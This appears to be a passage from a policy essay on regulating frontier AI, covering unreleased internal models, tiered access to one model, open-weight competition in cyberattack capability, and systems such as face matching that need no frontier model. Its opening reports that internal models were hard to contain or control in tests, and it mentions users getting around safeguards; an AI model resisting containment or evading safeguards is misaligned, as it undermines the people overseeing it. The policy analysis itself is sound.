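A developer can also train a model and never release it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models were hard to contain or control, and many employees no longer believe their companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

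Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals and careless users, but employees would still use them, perhaps to write the company's code or design its next model. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

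Rules that apply at release don't cover models that developers use internally but haven't released. Trump's June order asks for government access 30 days before release, but developers may never release some models. The EU's duties mainly concern models that a developer puts on the European market. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, because it requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. In the White House accord, companies also promise monitoring during and after training, which should cover unreleased models if they keep their word.

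A strict release rule could even make the problem worse. A company that has to pass difficult tests before selling a model, but none before its own staff use it, has a reason to use the model internally for longer. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't have this weakness, because it applies before the model exists.

Internal use also affects estimates of the open-weight lag because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, the delay between its first use and Kimi's release would have been about five months instead of two. Outsiders would then be further behind than the published figures suggest, as would regulators who rely on testing public models.

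### One model under two access rules

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The company explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

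A rule can treat two groups of users differently even when they use the same model. This works because customers never receive the weights, so Anthropic can reject an applicant or withdraw access later. The government can also restrict access. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

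Two access tiers are still less secure than two different models, because a user might find a way around Fable's safeguards and an employee of an approved organisation might misuse Mythos. Competition from open-weight models is another problem. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that their progress had already made the debate over who should have access to Mythos pointless.

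Test results from August suggest that this was only partly true. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent. But on a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a six-hour trial, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore still kept the public from using its stronger ability to build working attacks, which is the ability attackers need most.

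Z.ai also restricted access to GLM-5.3 at first. In August it was giving the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios reported, but by October Epoch AI was listing it as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. A developer can drop voluntary access tiers at any time, and it can't restore them after publishing the weights.

### Systems that need no frontier model

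Many of the systems that police and armies use do not come from a frontier model at all, so there is nothing to move. Face matching is a good example. A large face-matching network needs about 24 billion operations to process one photograph. Suppose a developer trains it on 6 million photographs and shows it each one 20 times. The same calculation as for a drone's recognition software gives a total of

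6 million × 20 × 3 × 24 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The European compute threshold for large models is more than a million times higher. A single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could finish the work in about six hours. The drone software needs even less compute.

A limit on frontier training would therefore not stop a police force from scanning crowds or an army from building drones that choose their own targets. Both technologies also predate today's frontier models, as San Francisco's 2019 ban on city agencies using facial recognition and Britain's Brimstone missile show.

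Conversely, an army could build a million self-guiding drones without breaking a limit on large training runs, and it could not combine their recognition programs into a model that plans cyberattacks. Drone makers and police forces therefore don't add to the number of organisations that a training rule has to bind. The best reason for keeping the scores separate is that failure to govern one of these targets is weak evidence that the other can't be governed.

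The separation is weaker where general-purpose models are taking over work that narrow software used to do. Hacking already depends heavily on these models. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, and Chinese police are trying DeepSeek's models on surveillance video. A training limit could slow progress in all of these uses.

Small drones may eventually depend partly on frontier training too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. A drone that carried such a model might follow spoken orders or explain what it sees, and those abilities would come partly from the earlier frontier training. But an army that only wants a drone to recognise a tank would still not need such a model.

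### Which scores should change?

Some scores for general-purpose models fall when the models move between uses, but scores for narrow systems do not change. The table divides two of the original targets by the purpose of the rule.

| Rule | Total before | Total after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models: consumer safeguards, such as a notice that a chatbot is not human | 6 | 6 | The rule concerns the product, wherever else the model goes |
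| Hosted models: keeping a dangerous ability from the public | 6 | 2, once an equally able open-weight model is out | Few actors and verifiability both fall from 2 to 0 |
| Hosted models: a supplier's limits on military use | 6 | 4 | Verifiability falls from 2 to 0, because the supplier can't see the use |
| Frontier training: reporting that begins at release | 6 | 5 | Verifiability falls from 1 to 0 for models that stay internal |
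| Frontier training: a limit on size | 4 | 4 | It applies before anyone can move the model |
| Live police facial recognition: limits on scanning crowds | 4 | 4 | Face matching needs no frontier model |
| Small autonomous weapons: a ban | 2 | 2 | Recognising targets needs no frontier model |

Prospects change most for rules that try to keep a dangerous ability from the public. These rules have the advantages of a hosted model only until someone publishes equivalent weights, which has recently taken two to seven months on most measures. A score for such a rule is therefore temporary.

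The score of 4 for a supplier's limits on military use is probably still too high. Having few suppliers normally helps, but a single supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" can undo the conditions the others set. A law binding all suppliers would remove this weakness, but checking compliance would still require access to classified systems.

The limit on training runs keeps its score of 2 for few actors only if it also binds the makers of the leading open-weight models. Adding Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon and the French company Mistral to the five leading American developers gives 11, just within the cutoff of about a dozen. If the rule left out the Chinese companies, it would have fewer parties and might be easier to pass, but within months it could be restraining American developers without preventing anyone else from getting the abilities in question.
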